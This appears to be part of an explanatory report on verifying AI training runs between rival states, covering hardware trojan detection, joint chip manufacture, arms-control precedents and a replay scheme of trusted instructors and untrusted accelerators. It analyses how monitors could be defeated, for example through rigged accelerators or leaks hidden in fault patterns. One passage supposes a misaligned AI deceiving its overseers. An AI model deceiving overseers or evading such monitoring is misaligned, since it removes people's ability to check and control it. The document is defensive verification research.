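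X-ray imaging sometimes destroys the chip. A CT scan has to view the sample from many sides, and a flat chip viewed edge-on is too thick for the beam to pass through. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022), in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope*, note that most laboratory instruments of this kind therefore destroy everything outside a region a few micrometres across. This is a serious limitation in a search for trojans, because the examiner usually doesn't know which region to keep.

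A related technique, laminography, avoids the edge-on view by rotating the chip around a tilted axis, so a flat sample can stay in one piece. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites a case where this technique imaged a chip made with a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Such an image needs roughly a million exposures, taken from several hundred beam positions at each of a few thousand viewing angles.

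Laboratory machines are more convenient, but their images are less sharp. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, February 2026) describes a machine at NIST that fires electrons at a thin platinum film on the back of the chip. The film gives off X-rays from a spot about 100 nanometres wide, and they spread out through the circuit to a detector 25 centimetres away. The team imaged an area of about 25 by 10 micrometres, on a chip from a 130-nanometre process, in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours using the previous detector. Their analysis suggests that less than two hours would have given comparable quality.

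The resolution was 75–80 nanometres, far too coarse to show the transistors in a modern accelerator. The team also had to remove all but six of the chip's circuit layers and thin the silicon to 8.6 micrometres before imaging, which would stop an accelerator from working.

### How long a whole accelerator would take

*Verification for International AI Governance* claimed in 2025 that no known non-destructive technique could image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-edge chip. The claim still holds for whole chips, but resolution was no longer the obstacle, because the Swiss experiment had already reached 4 nanometres, which is fine enough for a 7-nanometre chip. The table below scales published results to an accelerator of 800 square millimetres.

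The last row comes from RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), another IARPA program. Its target was a machine that could image every layer of one square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in less than 25 days.

| Method | Published result or target | Time for 800 mm² (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electron microscope, 28 nm chip, cells only | 0.962 mm² in about 36 hours | About 3.4 years |
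| NIST laboratory X-ray, 75–80 nm resolution | About 250 µm² in about 10 hours | About 3,700 years |
| Swiss synchrotron X-ray, 4 nm resolution | 14,000 resolution elements per second | About 280,000 years |
| RAVEN target | 1 cm² in 25 days | 200 days |

These figures are rough estimates for one machine running continuously at its published speed. The synchrotron figure assumes cubic resolution elements 4 nanometres wide and circuitry 10 micrometres deep. The brighter beam might allow a fortyfold increase in speed, which would reduce the synchrotron figure to about 7,000 years. Long exposure to X-rays can also damage transistors, so a chip may not work properly after imaging even if it stays in one piece.

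Of the three existing methods, only electron microscopy is close to fast enough to be practical. About 40 microscopes could share the pieces of one chip and finish in a month. However, accelerators have smaller features than the 28-nanometre chip. If the examiner needed pixels half as wide, there would be four times as many, and one microscope would take nearly 14 years. Photographing the wiring layers would add more time.

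Older and simpler chips are much easier to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* accepts that examiners can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, and suggests that future work find the practical limit. The results for the four chips in the 2023 study show that examiners can check the cells of a small 28-nanometre chip in a few days, if the chip contains no look-alike pairs and they trust the layout file.

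### Destroying a sample

Since close examination destroys the chip, an inspector can apply it only to a sample. Suppose the inspector buys 10,000 accelerators for a replay cluster, picks 100 at random after delivery, and examines them so thoroughly that no trojan could escape. If 1% of the 10,000 have a trojan, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about

$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$

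or 63%. If only one of the 10,000 is altered, the chance is 100/10,000, or 1%. For a 95% chance of catching that single chip, the inspector would have to destroy 9,500 of them.

Real examinations would do worse. If examiners recognised an altered chip only half the time, the 63% would fall to about 39%. Imaging 100 accelerators at the speed of the 28-nanometre study would also take about 340 years of microscope time.

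Sampling works best against a trojan in the masks. An 800-square-millimetre chip almost fills the area that a lithography machine can print at once, so a mask normally holds only one copy of the chip and every print from it is the same. A trojan in the mask is therefore in all 10,000 chips, and thoroughly examining one chip is enough. To alter only a few chips, the foundry would have to make a second mask for at least one layer and use it on selected wafers, or rewire finished chips individually with an ion beam. A state could afford either, but both require extra work and involve more people who might reveal the trojan.

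### When one altered chip is enough

*Verification for International AI Governance* points out that random inspection meaningfully constrains an attacker who has to modify many chips, but cannot protect a system that a single modified chip could compromise. Its example is a chip inside a protected cluster that gives an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data.

In a replay, one altered chip might be enough for a false pass if it made the final comparison between the recomputed weights and the declared ones. The inspector can avoid this by running the comparison on a separate computer from a trusted supplier, since it takes far less computation than the training step. The inspector can also choose at random which accelerators replay each step. If one of the remaining 9,900 chips is altered and a step runs on a single chip, the altered one will be chosen about once in 9,900 times.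 But a large model has to be spread over many chips. If a step needs 1,000 of them, the altered chip will be among them about 10% of the time, though it will handle only part of the calculation.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the other 9,900 chips match it. *Verification for International AI Governance* says there is no known way to prove two chips identical. Imaging would destroy the chips, and electrical measurements vary from chip to chip even when the circuitry is the same.

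The inspector can also record the power consumption of the 100 chips before destroying them. If the images show no trojans, those recordings can serve as the reference for Agrawal and colleagues' fingerprint test on the other 9,900 chips, although this would not make the test more sensitive to very small trojans.

### Proving the result to the other side

An inspector who reports a trojan may have to convince a state that denies it, even though the inspection destroyed the chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, discusses this problem without finding a full solution. One idea is to stop partway and keep the rest of the chip as evidence. But a half-destroyed chip can no longer use its secret key to prove its identity, so it might also need a physical watermark. Another idea is to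 examine the chip in public, as is done with some vote recounts.

The notes also suggest slipping altered chips into the sample to test the examiners. The manufacturer would have to make those chips, which could create new opportunities for an attack. The red team's 2023 method avoids this risk. Someone secretly changes a few cells in the examiners' copy of the layout file, and competent examiners should report the mismatches.

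Both sides could send experts to watch the examination, but the inspector's experts would then see detailed images of Huawei's chip design. The layout file would reveal even more. Huawei and the Chinese government would have to accept that loss of secrecy before cooperating in the examination of even one Ascend accelerator.

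## The second answer: making chips under joint supervision

Rivals who cannot verify finished chips could watch each other design and manufacture them. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes this for advanced chips, because nobody can check a finished one thoroughly without destroying it. Observers from both sides would review the design, confirm that the foundry received the same layout file they had reviewed, and follow the wafers through the fab and packaging. This supervision would make the years needed to image a whole accelerator less of an obstacle.

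The Trusted Foundry Program also relied on controlling the process, but with one government vetting its own suppliers. Under joint supervision, each side has to assume that the other will cheat if it can. American and Soviet technical teams set some precedent for this when they developed nuclear verification methods together during the Cold War.

### What the observers would do

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an international body might supervise production of a "guarantee processor", a small security chip that would share a sealed enclosure with an AI accelerator. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this chip would monitor all the instructions and data entering and leaving the accelerator.

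The international body could lock the manufacturing machines to the guarantee processor's design, so that each machine would need a representative's authorization to make anything else. It could also keep staff in the fab. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the finished chips, preferably the international body, several member states, or both. Examiners would then image chips in great detail and compare them with the design.

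To get a backdoor past these safeguards, a cheater would have to tamper with several machines without the staff noticing and add the backdoor to particular batches. It would then have to rig the random allocation so that those batches went to a testing site it had also compromised. The last round of sampling and imaging would also have to miss them.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for combining checks in this way. Its threat model covers attacks from design through manufacturing and identifies the most damaging. It compares existing countermeasures and concludes that no single one gives enough protection. The gaps in layout hashes, electrical tests and imaging support this conclusion.

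Applying every check to every chip would be very expensive, so Ilhan and colleagues recommend stricter assurance for the chips whose corruption would matter most. In a replay machine, a chip that decides whether two sets of weights match would need the most checks, while one that controls a cooling fan would need far fewer, provided it had no access to the data. Ilhan and colleagues also want neutral third parties to do the verifying, and methods of sharing data that protect the manufacturer's secrets. Ben Harack, the lead author of *Verification for International AI Governance*, also co-wrote the paper by Ilhan and colleagues, so the two publications are not fully independent support for the idea.

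### When suppliers work together

Several layers of checks help most when a cheater has to defeat each one separately. Suppose a cheater must do four things, each with a 20% chance of success: tamper with the machines unnoticed, rig the allocation, corrupt the testing site and escape the final sample. If these chances are independent, the cheater succeeds with probability 0.2⁴, or one in 625. But if the cheater is the organization that runs the fab, and it also controls the allocation, it only has to corrupt the testing site and escape the final sample. Its probability of success rises to 0.2², or one in 25.

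*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), examines how the danger changes when suppliers cooperate. It considers three parties that could insert a trojan: the designer, the manufacturer, and the integrator, which combines the designer's work with blocks bought from other companies. It gives a severity of 10 to the case where all three work together, then removes one party at a time.

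| Parties working together | Severity of the trojan threat |
| --- | --- |
| Designer, integrator and manufacturer | 10 |
| Designer and integrator | 8 |
| Integrator and manufacturer | 6 |

Removing the designer reduces the threat most. A designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to detect. For the same reason, Rekhi and colleagues also consider a designer working with an integrator more dangerous than a designer working with a manufacturer.

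The scores are judgments, and Rekhi and colleagues stress that they show only which combinations are worse, not by how much. They also argue that more conspirators would insert more trojans, so at least one would be more likely to go unnoticed. This argument is incomplete because more trojans also give examiners more chances to find one, and a single discovery could expose the whole plot. A more convincing reason why more conspirators pose a greater threat is that they can combine their knowledge and access.

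The ranking means that, under joint supervision, both sides have to watch the fab and also review the design before manufacture begins. Even if observers made it impossible for the manufacturer to cheat, the severity would fall only from 10 to 8, because the designer and integrator could still put a trojan in the layout file.

Rekhi and colleagues also treat testing as critical because a dishonest tester could let altered chips through, even though testers in their model do not insert trojans themselves. This supports having a separate party do the testing. They rule out trojans being inserted after fabrication, but tampering is still possible during packaging, so the observers would need to stay until the package was sealed.

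### Secrets, process steps and instruments

*Verification for International AI Governance* expects companies such as TSMC and Nvidia to strongly resist letting observers into foundries, because they owe their lead partly to trade secrets. Their home governments would also see the loss of those secrets as an economic and perhaps military risk. The report calls for a way to supervise production without revealing the secrets, but treats this as an unsolved problem for leading-edge chips.

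Even showing an inspector the layout file can require the foundry's permission. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on supply chains that users could verify for themselves, explains that a foundry gives its customers a process design kit, which includes the standard cells. Foundries usually keep the kit confidential because it can reveal details of the manufacturing process. Their agreements also forbid customers to publish layout files made with it. Some foundries have opened the kits for old processes, the most advanced of which that Flashbots found was 130-nanometre.

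The number of steps is another obstacle. Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a page from a company that sells inspection software, says an advanced logic chip takes more than 1,000. If observers followed 99% of 1,000 steps, they would miss ten, and changing one of those might be enough to insert a Trojan. Observers standing beside a machine would also learn little about what it does to features a few nanometres wide. If a foundry used a slightly altered mask to change the doping of a few transistors, they would see the operator load it and run the machine as usual.

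The observers would therefore need instruments, but these would contain chips that someone else had made, so they could be compromised too. A microscope supplied by the fab might hide an alteration, and the fab would worry that one brought by the observers was recording its secrets.

A long list of procedures can obscure this problem without solving it. Johnston and Warner (2020), in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, warn against measures that look secure but barely hinder a malicious opponent. They assessed security systems at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and say they frequently found such measures, including in international nuclear safeguards. Their warning applies to any fab visit where observers watch the procedures but cannot independently measure the chip.

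Ansari proposes a less demanding standard, which requires only that tampering with governance hardware leave evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. That would deter Shavit's covert adversary, which cheats only when it expects not to be caught. But it works only if the inspector can find the evidence, and while a broken seal on a machine is easy to see, an altered transistor may take months of imaging to find.

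### One measuring device for two rivals

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, but a warhead's radiation can reveal secrets about its design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a radiation detector with electronics that analyse the detailed measurement and show the inspector only a simple result. Both states have to trust this device, as they would have to trust a shared replay machine.

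The host, whose warhead is under inspection, and the inspector need different assurances. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls these certification and authentication. Certification assures the host that the measuring device will not leak secrets, and authentication assures the inspector that the result is genuine. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001) defines authentication as confirming that a system is built as designed, works as designed, and has no hidden feature that would let a false declaration pass. In a replay, the host is the inspected party, and the secrets are its weights and training data.

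Either concern is fairly easy to deal with alone. The host could build the device itself and be confident that it did not leak, or the inspector could build it and be confident in the result. Satisfying both is harder because each side wants to be the last to handle the device, and whoever is last could alter it.

The Los Alamos paper proposes joint development followed by random selection. The host certifies several copies of the device. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and one or more others to take away and examine. The host does not know in advance which copy will take the measurements, and the inspector never has to take apart the copy used near the warhead.

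Suppose the host supplies ten copies and has secretly altered two. The inspector picks one to use and three to examine, and the examination always recognises an altered copy. The chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and finds nothing wrong with the other three is

$\dfrac{2}{10} \times \dfrac{6}{9} \approx 0.13$

If the host alters two copies, which gives it the best chance of success, the inspector has about a 53% chance of finding an altered copy among the three. Those are poor odds for a cheater that fears exposure, but they assume that the examination can recognise an altered copy. That is realistic for a simple circuit board and much less so for an accelerator.

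### What the warhead researchers built

The United Kingdom and Norway jointly designed an information barrier and tested it in a series of exercises. The design was simple, cheap, modular and battery-powered, and each country built a prototype. A gamma-ray detector sent its measurements to a control unit, which showed a green light if it found the expected material and a red one if it did not. In the exercises, Norway played "Torland", an invented country with nuclear weapons, and Britain played "Luvania", an invented country without them. In 2009, Luvania's inspectors monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon.

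The exercises showed that teams from two countries could agree on a device and build it. They were a weaker test of whether rivals would trust it, because Britain and Norway are allies and the mock weapon contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, instead of weapons material. According to the UK government, the substitution avoided the risk of spreading weapons knowledge and let the participants discuss the technical problems freely. It also meant the barrier had no real weapons secrets to protect.

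Work on the barrier continued through 2015. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper presented to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the project had also run six exercises since 2013 with students from countries including Russia, the United States and Egypt.

Despite this work, Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that no viable and widely accepted system had emerged in almost thirty years. Researchers had built several prototypes but struggled to show that these contained no hidden switches or side channels. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, describe three decades of continuing research, including US working groups on information barriers and authentication that first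 met in 1999 and 2000. Research continues, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's page *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper on detecting tampering by comparing how different gamma-ray detectors respond to unusual inputs.

Kütt and Glaser responded by making the electronics much simpler. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors and features 8 micrometres wide, large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. Its designers had no reason to expect it to be used for warhead inspections, so they are unlikely to have built in a way to cheat. Someone could still make an altered copy today and pass it off as old, but examiners could compare it with other 6502s under a microscope.

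An inspector could apply the same idea to accelerators by choosing ones made before anyone was negotiating an agreement. This would make a trojan designed specifically for replay less likely, but the chips could still contain a general-purpose backdoor. They would also be just as hard to examine. Nvidia's Blackwell has about 50 million times as many transistors as the 6502.

Other researchers have tried to avoid processors altogether. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)*, which presents a method for detecting explosives in warheads, describes an information barrier made from analog electronics, which can process a signal without running software. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) point out that someone can manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor, and they describe a proof-of-concept sensor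 whose material records neutrons without any trusted electronics. An inspector cannot avoid computers in a replay, because the replay is itself a computation.

Timing also mattered in the warhead work. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues found in *Authentication Procedures* (2001) that early decisions about design and purchasing could make later authentication fairly straightforward or very difficult. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty depended partly on equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet factory, and work on that equipment had begun years before the signing. States that wanted a jointly made chip for replay would also have to start well before they needed it.

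### A small checking chip or a full accelerator

Joint production looks much more realistic for a small chip made with an older process than for an accelerator, because the foundry has fewer secrets to lose and examiners can check samples of the finished chip. At the speed achieved in the 2023 study, one electron microscope would need about 16 days to photograph the cells of a 10-square-millimetre chip made with a 28-nanometre process, compared with more than three years for an 800-square-millimetre chip.

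Either side could host the work. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) says China has large capacity in older processes but remains constrained in several advanced parts of the industry. The United States also has older fabs, including some that the Trusted Foundry Program accredited. The two sides could publish the design and pay outsiders to look for flaws, as *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests for verification systems. That would expose mistakes and backdoors in the design, but not changes made later in the fab.

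The same report says states could design, build and install verification hardware outside the accelerator in as little as several months. That seems optimistic for a new chip made jointly. Fabrication alone can take about three months, and the two sides would first have to agree on a design and on who could enter the fab.

The smaller chip would be much slower. According to Flashbots, moving the same chip between a 130-nanometre and a 28-nanometre process can change its cost by a factor of 20 and its speed or power use by a factor of 5 to 10. Even 28 nanometres is far behind the leading edge. Wahby, Howald and colleagues warn in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016) that hardware from a trusted source may be orders of magnitude worse in performance or price than the most advanced untrusted hardware.

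Whether that matters depends on the job. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the jointly made chip performs a billion operations a second. Comparing the recomputed weights with the declared ones takes three operations per weight (subtract, square and add), or about 3 × 10^12 in total. The chip could finish in 50 minutes if it could read the weights fast enough.

The training step itself takes far more computation, roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word). For a batch of four million tokens, the total is about 2.4 × 10^19 operations. This would take the small chip about 760 years, and an accelerator doing 10^15 operations a second less than seven hours.

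A larger jointly made accelerator could close part of this gap, and replay needs only a sample of the training steps. But examiners could not image it quickly, and the rounding mismatch would return unless the two sides designed the accelerator to reproduce the training chips' arithmetic.

The most useful jointly made chip would therefore be a small one that checks the hashes and makes the final comparison. An honest developer would not have to fear that the inspector's computer would falsely report a mismatch at that stage, and the inspector would not have to rely on the developer's computer to report a real one. Accelerators would still have to re-execute the training step. If they were rigged to produce the weights in a false record, the small chip would correctly report that the recomputed weights matched the recorded ones. To prevent this, the accelerators would also have to be made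 under joint supervision, unless the two sides could arrange the replay so that they did not need to trust the same accelerators.

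## The third answer: use chips that neither side need trust in common

A small chip that both sides trust could compare two sets of weights, but it would be far too slow to recompute a training step. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side check the other with devices that it alone trusts, while fast accelerators that neither side has to trust do the heavy computation.

Cankaya argues against jointly trusted processors largely because the warhead researchers failed to produce an accepted device in three decades. Even a sound processor would not be enough, because data reaches it through other chips. In an optical network link, for example, a signal processor in the receiver turns varying light into bits, and an attacker could corrupt that chip instead.

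Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months using parts already on sale, whereas a new accelerator takes years to develop. Cankaya also wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

The draft overstates how hard doping trojans are to detect when it calls this nearly impossible even with an electron microscope. Sugawara and colleagues detected such changes on a test chip, but searching a whole accelerator for them would still take years.

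### The instructor and the executor

Cankaya splits the replay machine into two parts. The instructor is a small device that its owner trusts. The executor is a fast commercial accelerator that its owner does not trust. A check of one stretch of training would go like this:

1. The inspected party supplies the starting weights, the optimizer's running averages, the batches, the code and the claimed final weights. The instructor hashes them and confirms that they fit the commitment.
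2. The instructor sends the executor everything except the claimed final weights.
3. The executor runs the training steps and returns its own final weights.
4. The instructor measures the distance between the two sets of weights and reports a match if it is within the tolerance.

Blinding means withholding the claimed output from the executor. Take the model with a single weight, w = 2, which one training step should change to 2.18. Suppose the developer secretly trained on other data and declares a result of 2.50. A correct executor returns 2.18, and the instructor reports a mismatch. A rigged executor would have to return 2.50 to cause a false pass, but it has never received that number. A trojan could succeed only by getting the claimed output some other way, such as from a message hidden in the inputs, which the inspected party supplies.

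The instructor is the inspector's trusted computing base, meaning the hardware and software that must work correctly for the inspector to believe the result. Its jobs are simple. It hashes files, manages memory, compares numbers, and checks that both sides have signed a program before the executor runs it. Engineers could build it from an FPGA, and Cankaya thinks it may be the only part of the replay machine that needs custom hardware.

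This makes the first answer, using only chips from fabs one controls, much more practical. An inspector's home industry can probably make an instructor even if it can't make a competitive accelerator.

TrustGuard, an earlier research design, is a partial precedent. A small "sentry" chip sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world, repeats the processor's arithmetic, and blocks any output it cannot confirm. The designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype sentry on an FPGA from 3,543 lines of hardware code. Cankaya considers the code short enough for a mathematical proof that the sentry works as specified.

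However, the sentry protects an ordinary processor that the design assumes everyone trusts. Cankaya expects that engineers could build the instructor and executor quickly and then try to break them, but this is still a forecast.

### Cross-checking the results

A single instructor and executor pair reassures only its owner. If a US inspector's pair reports a mismatch, a Chinese developer cannot tell whether the report is genuine. Each side therefore runs its own pair on the same inputs, and Cankaya recommends adding at least one more that a third party trusts. All the pairs would sit in the developer's data center, in a guarded room with no network connection except a few controlled links. The equipment might fill only three server racks.

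A result leaves the room only if all the pairs agree. This protects both sides:

| Inspector's pair | Developer's pair | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | Match | The room releases the result |
| Mismatch | Mismatch | The room releases the hashes of the suspicious data, and an investigation follows |
| Match | Mismatch | The room releases no result, and the disagreement starts an investigation |
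| Mismatch | Match | The room releases no result, and the disagreement starts an investigation |

The developer cannot produce a false pass by rigging its devices, because the inspector's instructor must also report a match. The inspector cannot get a false alarm released either, because the developer's pair would contradict it. Either side could still block a result by making its pair disagree, but the other side would notice, and the third party's pair would give some indication of which side was at fault.

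Aircraft and railway systems have long compared the outputs of several computers before acting on them, mostly to guard against accidental faults. N-Variant Systems, a software design, runs different versions of a program and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker needs one input that defeats every version at once.

SAFER PATH was designed specifically to counter hardware trojans. It uses a small trusted part to supervise banks of untrusted commercial processors. The design calls for processors of different kinds, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA. The prototype therefore showed that the arrangement could run, but did not test whether chips of different origin would avoid failing in the same way.

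### Keeping the weights in the room

The inspector's devices work on the developer's real weights and training data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The parts that guard against leaks are the only ones both sides have to inspect. They are mainly optical components and sealed enclosures, which contain no logic for an attacker to corrupt.

The inspector needs to send challenges into the room that specify which hashes to check, without getting anything back along the same line. A one-way link, or data diode, makes this possible. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The developer can also monitor the line for light travelling the wrong way.

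For monitoring, the developer uses an optical splitter, which sends a copy of a signal down a second fibre. A splitter on the inspector's outgoing line gives the developer a copy of every message to compare with its own calculation. In the simplest kind of splitter, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres together, and an examiner can check the join under a microscope. The two sides could also agree that either may remove a splitter at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

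A copy of the message may not reveal everything the signal carries, because a malicious transmitter could hide data in the timing of its pulses or in slight changes of wavelength. To remove this hidden data, the developer's equipment converts the light to electrical bits and sends them on with a fresh laser, in batches or at random intervals.

This equipment could have altered the message, so another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the inspector's device, which compares it with the original. If the two differ, the device must alert the inspector through a channel that the developer cannot block. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open problem.

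The inspector's device could also leak information by deliberately returning a wrong answer, causing a disagreement that the inspector would notice. Cankaya counts each fault as one leaked bit and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults, beyond which they would investigate.

The pattern of faults can carry more than that. If the limit were ten faults in 1,000 checks, there would be about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose which ten checks failed, enough to encode roughly 78 bits. That is far too little to steal a model, but enough to reveal the answers to about 78 yes-or-no questions about it.

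Cankaya also leaves open how to supply the room with power securely, since a power cable can carry a hidden signal.

### Deterring a covert adversary

The scheme does not try to make cheating impossible. Like Shavit, Cankaya relies on deterring a covert adversary, a model that the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell developed. In Cankaya's version, deterrence works when

$q \times C > G$

Here $q$ is the probability that the inspector detects the cheating, $C$ is what the cheater loses if caught, and $G$ is the expected gain. If $C$ is 20 times $G$, a detection probability of just over 5% is enough.

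Unlike an open attacker, who can keep trying until something works, a covert attacker has to stay hidden on every attempt. If each attempt carries a 10% risk of detection, the inspector has about an 88% chance of catching a covert attacker who makes 20 attempts.

The model has limits. A state could secretly practise on a copy of the replay machine and use only attacks that had worked reliably there, although the real system might differ from the copy. A state ready to abandon the agreement would also have little to lose from exposure.

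Cankaya published the draft to attract criticism, and several readers questioned this part of it. One pointed out that the draft considers only human adversaries. A misaligned AI model might also try to deceive its overseers, and might not care what happened after it was caught.

Other readers doubted that detection would deter anyone if the system also raised many false alarms. A cheater could hide among them and teach the inspector to ignore warnings. These readers were mainly criticising the AI programs Cankaya would use to judge what a model was being used for. Comparing two sets of weights needs less judgment, but poorly understood rounding differences could also cause false alarms. In the draft, Cankaya accepts the problem and says both sides must agree in advance on a procedure for telling errors from cheating.

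### How many steps to check

The probability of detection depends on how many steps the inspector replays. The calculation is the same as for examining a random sample of chips. If a share $p$ of the training steps is false, and the inspector checks $n$ steps at random, the chance that none of the false steps is among them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest false share that could plausibly have escaped:

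$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \dfrac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

With 1,000 clean checks, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.3% of the steps are false. Cankaya gives these figures:

| Clean checks | False share is below (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a false share of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 26% |
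| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The number of checks needed does not grow with the length of the run. Checking one step of a trillion-weight model takes just under seven hours of accelerator time, so checking 1,000 steps takes about 280 accelerator-days. A hundred accelerators could finish in about three days, whether the full run had 100,000 steps or a million.

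This assumes that the developer saved the weights before every step. If it saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps, each check would have to replay all 100 and would take a hundred times as much computation. But a trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so saving them 100,000 times would take 200 petabytes, even without the optimizer's averages.

The formula also assumes that checking a false step always reveals it. If checks catch only half of the false steps they examine, 1,000 clean checks put the limit at about 0.6%. If blinding fails and a rigged accelerator lets every false step pass, even a million clean checks set no limit.

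Even a small share of false steps can also be harmful. In a run of 100,000 steps, 0.3% would be about 300 false steps, and the developer might need only one to swap in weights trained elsewhere. A random sample of 1,000 steps would include that one only 1% of the time. Such a swap would usually cause a sudden jump in the weights, which the inspector could look for by comparing neighbouring checkpoints. That takes far less computation than replaying the steps between them. The developer could disguise the jump by spreading it over 300 steps, but the sample would then include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

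The inspector must choose the steps at random after receiving the commitment, or the developer could falsify only the steps it knew nobody would check. One reader suspected the draft gives the inspected party too much control over the sampling. The draft lets the inspector choose which hashes to challenge, but requires the two sides to agree on how much data each hash covers.

### FlexHEG's boundary of trust

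FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) also treats the accelerator as untrusted. Its security chip is called the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a version in which all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through an "interlock". The guarantee processor can then monitor this traffic without anyone having to understand or trust the accelerator's internal circuitry.

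The guarantee processor would check the accelerator's arithmetic by recomputing a random part of each result. FlexHEG's trusted chip therefore has to be more powerful than the instructor in Cankaya's scheme, which only compares results that the executor has computed. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 processing blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, though they say a less powerful chip could work.

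The main difference is that only one side has to trust an instructor, while with FlexHEG all parties have to trust the same guarantee processor and the enclosure around it. Baker and colleagues therefore describe FlexHEG-type devices as "mutually vetted". It is still difficult to make a chip that rivals both accept, although the guarantee processor is much smaller than an accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to earn that trust. The designers could publish the design, scan randomly chosen chips, and use FPGAs, whose regular structure may make alterations easier to spot.

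Another suggestion, similar to Cankaya's cross-checks, is to have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions, with any two able to outvote the third. Voting would keep the system running when one chip fails, but a rival and a third party it had corrupted could outvote a state. Cankaya's rule that all pairs must agree avoids this, though it lets any side block a result.

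FlexHEG also depends on its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, although opening a large share of those in a data center without detection would be difficult. Cankaya would use seals only as an extra layer and rely on guards, cameras and random inspections.

In return, FlexHEG could monitor training as it happens on every equipped accelerator, whereas replay examines a sample afterwards. It could also stop an accelerator that broke the rules. But in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne estimated that accelerators with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace those without it in frontier AI development. Adding FlexHEG to existing accelerators, perhaps through a new network card, might take two to four years if the parts fitted together easily.

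### Training that nobody declared

Even a perfect replay can show only that the declared run took place. The developer might have trained another model on accelerators that the inspector doesn't know about. One reader told Cankaya that the two sides would therefore need at least a chip-tracking system that both trusted. Cankaya, who had left the problem out of the draft, agreed that it was very important and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

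Baker and colleagues make the same division. In their framework, states check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and separately check that known data centers have accounted for all their computing and that no others are hidden. To find hidden sites, states would rely on intelligence agencies, staff interviews and whistleblower protections, with satellite images as a supplement.

Another reader worried that monitoring could make this problem worse. If monitored accelerators were slow and awkward to use, developers would have a reason to move serious work to unmonitored ones.

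For accelerators the inspector knows about, Cankaya proposes network taps, which copy and hash the traffic entering and leaving a group of machines. The developer would have to explain all of that traffic. This is easier for a finished model, which can run on a few hundred accelerators and exchanges mostly text with the outside. During training, accelerators constantly send one another huge amounts of data, so the inspector would have to either treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the very fast links inside it and probably examine only random samples of their traffic.

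A reader asked whether this would rule out training one model across several data centers. Cankaya replied that it need not, because the inspector could treat each site as an island and sample the links between them without warning. Cankaya also suggested that it probably makes sense to start by verifying the use of finished models, and to rely on audits of those models until methods for verifying training are ready. The scheme is therefore less developed for replaying training steps than for verifying the use of finished models, which it was mainly designed to do.

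### Different chips that have to agree

The cross-checks work only if the pairs produce results close enough to compare. Cankaya argues that they do not need identical hardware if the developer records enough detail about the original computation: the accelerator model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. A different processor can then add the numbers in the same order and round them the same way.

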